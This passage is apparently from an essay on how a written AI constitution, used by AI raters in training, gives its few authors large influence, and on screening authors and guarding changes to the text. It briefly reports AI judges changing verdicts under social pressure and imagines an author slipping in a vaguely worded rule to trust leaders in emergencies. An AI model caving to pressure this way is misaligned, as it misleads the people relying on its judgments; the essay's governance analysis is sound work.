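*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". According to Lawfare, it is more than 20,000 words long. Anthropic still uses human raters, but the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the later stages of training as aimed at the values in the constitution, and Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the same way.

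When an AI rater follows a written constitution, the few people who wrote it have much more influence than any human rater. According to its acknowledgements, Amanda Askell wrote most of *Claude's constitution*, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, three other people made important contributions, and several Claude models helped. If one sentence in a constitution changes an AI rater's choice in 1% of a million comparisons, it decides 10,000 of them. An InstructGPT rater ranked answers to about 830 prompts.

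AI raters don't get bored or enjoy cruelty, but they have other faults. When Wu used social pressure to get AI judges to change their verdicts, the typical model did so about 91% of the time. Using one model for every comparison also removes the benefit of a panel, because five copies of the same model tend to make the same mistake.

Authors are safer than uploads in one respect, because everyone can read what they wrote. A rule telling the AI to deceive poor people would be removed once people read it. A dangerous author would more likely add something that sounds reasonable, such as a rule to trust the company's leaders in an emergency, without defining "emergency". Colleagues and outside reviewers have a good chance of noticing this if they look for it, but they are less likely to notice something the author left out.

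A company needs only a few authors, so it can screen them strictly. If it picked five people by lottery, the chance that at least one had a dangerous disposition would be 6% at a base rate of 1.2% and 21% at a base rate of 4.5%. It could lower this chance by interviewing candidates' former subordinates and checking their records, as a project should before uploading someone. It should also choose authors from different backgrounds, since five decent philosophers from the same university may share blind spots that no personality test will detect.

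Screening the authors isn't enough if someone else can change the text. Chalkidis concludes that development teams, acting for their companies, most likely chose the goals for all six families of models. In an early paper, Anthropic researchers raised the possibility of an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise. More modestly, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asks Anthropic in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* to promise to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to say publicly if it overrules either.

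A promise like that would make secret changes harder, but the company could still break it. So screening matters most for the people who can approve a change to the constitution, including executives who didn't help write it. The company could also require several of them to agree to each change, and publish the change and the reasons for it before training a model on the new text.
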